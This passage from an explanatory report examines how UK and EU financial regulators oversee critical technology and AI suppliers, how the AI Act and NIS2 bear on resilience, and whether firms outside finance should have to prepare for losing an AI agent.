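| Deadline for telling the regulator | Promptly, under general duties of disclosure | Four hours after classifying an incident as major | 24 hours after a disruption exceeds tolerance; 72 hours for other material incidents | One hour after discovering a serious incident |

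### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

A bank cannot find out on its own how many other banks rely on the same supplier. Britain and the EU have therefore given regulators direct powers over a few technology companies.

In Britain, the Treasury designates a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. Three regulators then oversee its services to the financial sector. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four suppliers, which came under oversight on 13 July 2026: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

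Designated suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. They must also run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor.

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical in November 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they started from financial firms' own contract registers, then assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. A bank that leaves an AI supplier off its register therefore makes that supplier look less important to the authorities.

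Neither list includes a dedicated AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. This may change in the EU. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December thought such companies would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable.

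In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By early December, the Treasury had acted on this recommendation only for cloud providers. HM Treasury (2024) had said that it expected to designate only a small share of suppliers.

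Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds, so existing oversight may reach some AI services indirectly. It is unclear how far it does, because British oversight covers only specific systemic services, not a company's entire operations, as Wraight explains.

Designation also gives customers only limited protection. Under DORA, the lead overseer can inspect a supplier, demand information, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties. None of these powers would have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the US government ordered its withdrawal. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have even over the cloud providers they have designated. In both systems, financial firms remain responsible for coping when a supplier fails.

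### Trustworthy AI and resilient services

A firm could comply with every rule on responsible AI and still be unable to work without its AI agent. Shelby explains this by dividing the rules into two families, responsible AI and resilience. The EU's AI Act, the voluntary standards from the international body ISO and the US agency NIST, and Britain's AI principles are meant to make an AI system safe, fair, transparent and accountable. The resilience rules are meant to keep a service running when one of its parts fails.

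The two families of rules therefore treat the same supplier differently. Under rules on trustworthy AI, a model's developer mainly has to provide documents and evidence of compliance. A resilience team has to know whether the firm could replace the developer, and how many of the firm's services would stop if it couldn't. Shelby concludes that an accurate, fair and well-documented system can still be a severe liability if an important service relies on it and nobody has practised working without it.

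The AI Act mostly supports his view. Its main duties for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, cover only "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring, recruitment, and pricing life and health insurance. A deployer must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. It doesn't have to identify a substitute, set a limit on disruption or practise working without the system. The invented insurer's agent settles motor and household claims, which the Act doesn't list as high-risk.

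The Act's provision on robustness comes closest to addressing resilience. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers may achieve this with "backup or fail-safe plans". But the duty falls on the provider and concerns the system itself. The provider of a credit-scoring model could satisfy it with a backup server, but a lender using the model would still lose access if the provider withdrew it.

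Under the Act, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use. The Act does not require the deployer to prepare for the suspension. A lender that had to suspend its credit model and had no other way to assess applications would have to stop lending or break the law.

These high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but Shelby reports that a deal reached in May moved most of them to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but they don't oblige a developer to keep a model available. Financial firms can't wait for the AI Act's timetable, because their resilience duties are already in force.

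The Prudential Regulation Authority states that a service which continues with "insufficient integrity" is not within its impact tolerance, and it expects firms to test for this as well as for outages. If the invented insurer's agent underpaid water damage claims for weeks, the insurer could be in breach without any downtime. Shelby therefore overstates the gap in one respect when he warns that a tolerance based on duration would record no breach in a case of silent degradation. But the authority sets no error rate, so firms have to choose their own, and a firm that measures only time won't notice the breach.

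### Who has to comply

Outside finance, duties become weaker and then mostly disappear:

| Organisation | Duty to prepare for losing an AI agent |
|---|---|
| UK bank or larger insurer | Services, tolerances, maps and tests |
| EU financial firm | DORA, with lighter duties for some small firms |
| EU hospital, power company or water company, usually medium-sized or larger | Continuity planning and supply-chain security for its systems, under the NIS2 directive |
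| Ordinary company, such as a furniture retailer | No general duty |

NIS2 is an EU directive on cybersecurity that each member state puts into national law. It covers energy, transport, health, water, digital infrastructure and other sectors. Organisations must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. They need plans for backups, recovery and crises, but they don't have to set an impact tolerance or show that they could replace a model. Britain has older rules for similar sectors.

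These rules don't apply to a furniture retailer whose agent answers customers and issues refunds. The retailer doesn't have to map its dependence on the agent, keep a fallback or hold a yearly review, and the rules don't stop it from dismissing its whole customer service team the day the agent goes live. A few general laws still apply. European data protection law requires it to be able to restore access to personal data promptly after an incident. If it used AI to choose job applicants in the EU, it would count as a deployer of a high-risk AI system from December 2027. A company that sells to banks will also face resilience rules through its contracts, because banks have to ask about their suppliers.

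### Should more companies have these duties?

The main argument for extending financial regulators' rules to other industries is that outsiders bear much of the harm when a service stops. A company saves money by cutting its fallback, but its customers are the ones who have to wait during an outage. Financial regulators intervene for this reason, and it applies equally to a large landlord whose AI agent handles every request for urgent repairs.

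Failures at suppliers are also common. Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, covers the first annual report on incidents under DORA, which attributes a third of ICT failures to third parties. The figure includes technology failures of all kinds in finance, so it shows that suppliers matter but not how often AI agents fail. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for most other industries, because companies there don't have to report. Wider reporting duties would at least show whether dependence on agents is causing harm.

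However, most business processes can stop for a week without hurting anyone. A retailer that can't answer questions about sofas loses sales, which is reason enough for it to prepare. A legal duty to map agents would add paperwork, and a firm that does it only to satisfy an inspector may learn little.

Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. According to Shelby, the Financial Conduct Authority has declined to write AI-specific rules because the technology changes within months. This argument is stronger against rules about models than against a duty to keep a service running, which would stay the same whatever model a company used.

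The most serious objection for small firms is the staff time required, because much of the work doesn't shrink with the company. Suppose that mapping, one exercise and a written assessment take a ten-person firm 15 working days a year and a 1,000-person firm 300. At 220 working days per person, the small firm spends 0.7% of its staff time and the large one 0.14%, a fivefold difference. The small firm also has less power to make an AI supplier answer its questions.

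DORA exempts firms with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets from some duties. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out a simplified framework for certain other small firms. Australia gave smaller institutions an extra year to meet some of its continuity requirements.

However, a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its agents could cause. A five-person company might run the agent that dispatches carers to elderly people across a county, while a large retailer's agent recommends products. A wider duty would do more good if it depended on what happens to people when the service stops. It could require only that an organisation know which agents the service needs, name someone who can stop them, and show once a year that the essential part of the work can continue without them.

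Suppliers could bear some of the cost instead. If AI developers had to publish which hosts they depend on and give minimum notice before changing or retiring a model, one disclosure would serve thousands of customers. Small firms would gain most, since they can't negotiate such terms themselves. Suppliers would probably pass on some of the expense. British regulators face a similar problem and are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical suppliers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).
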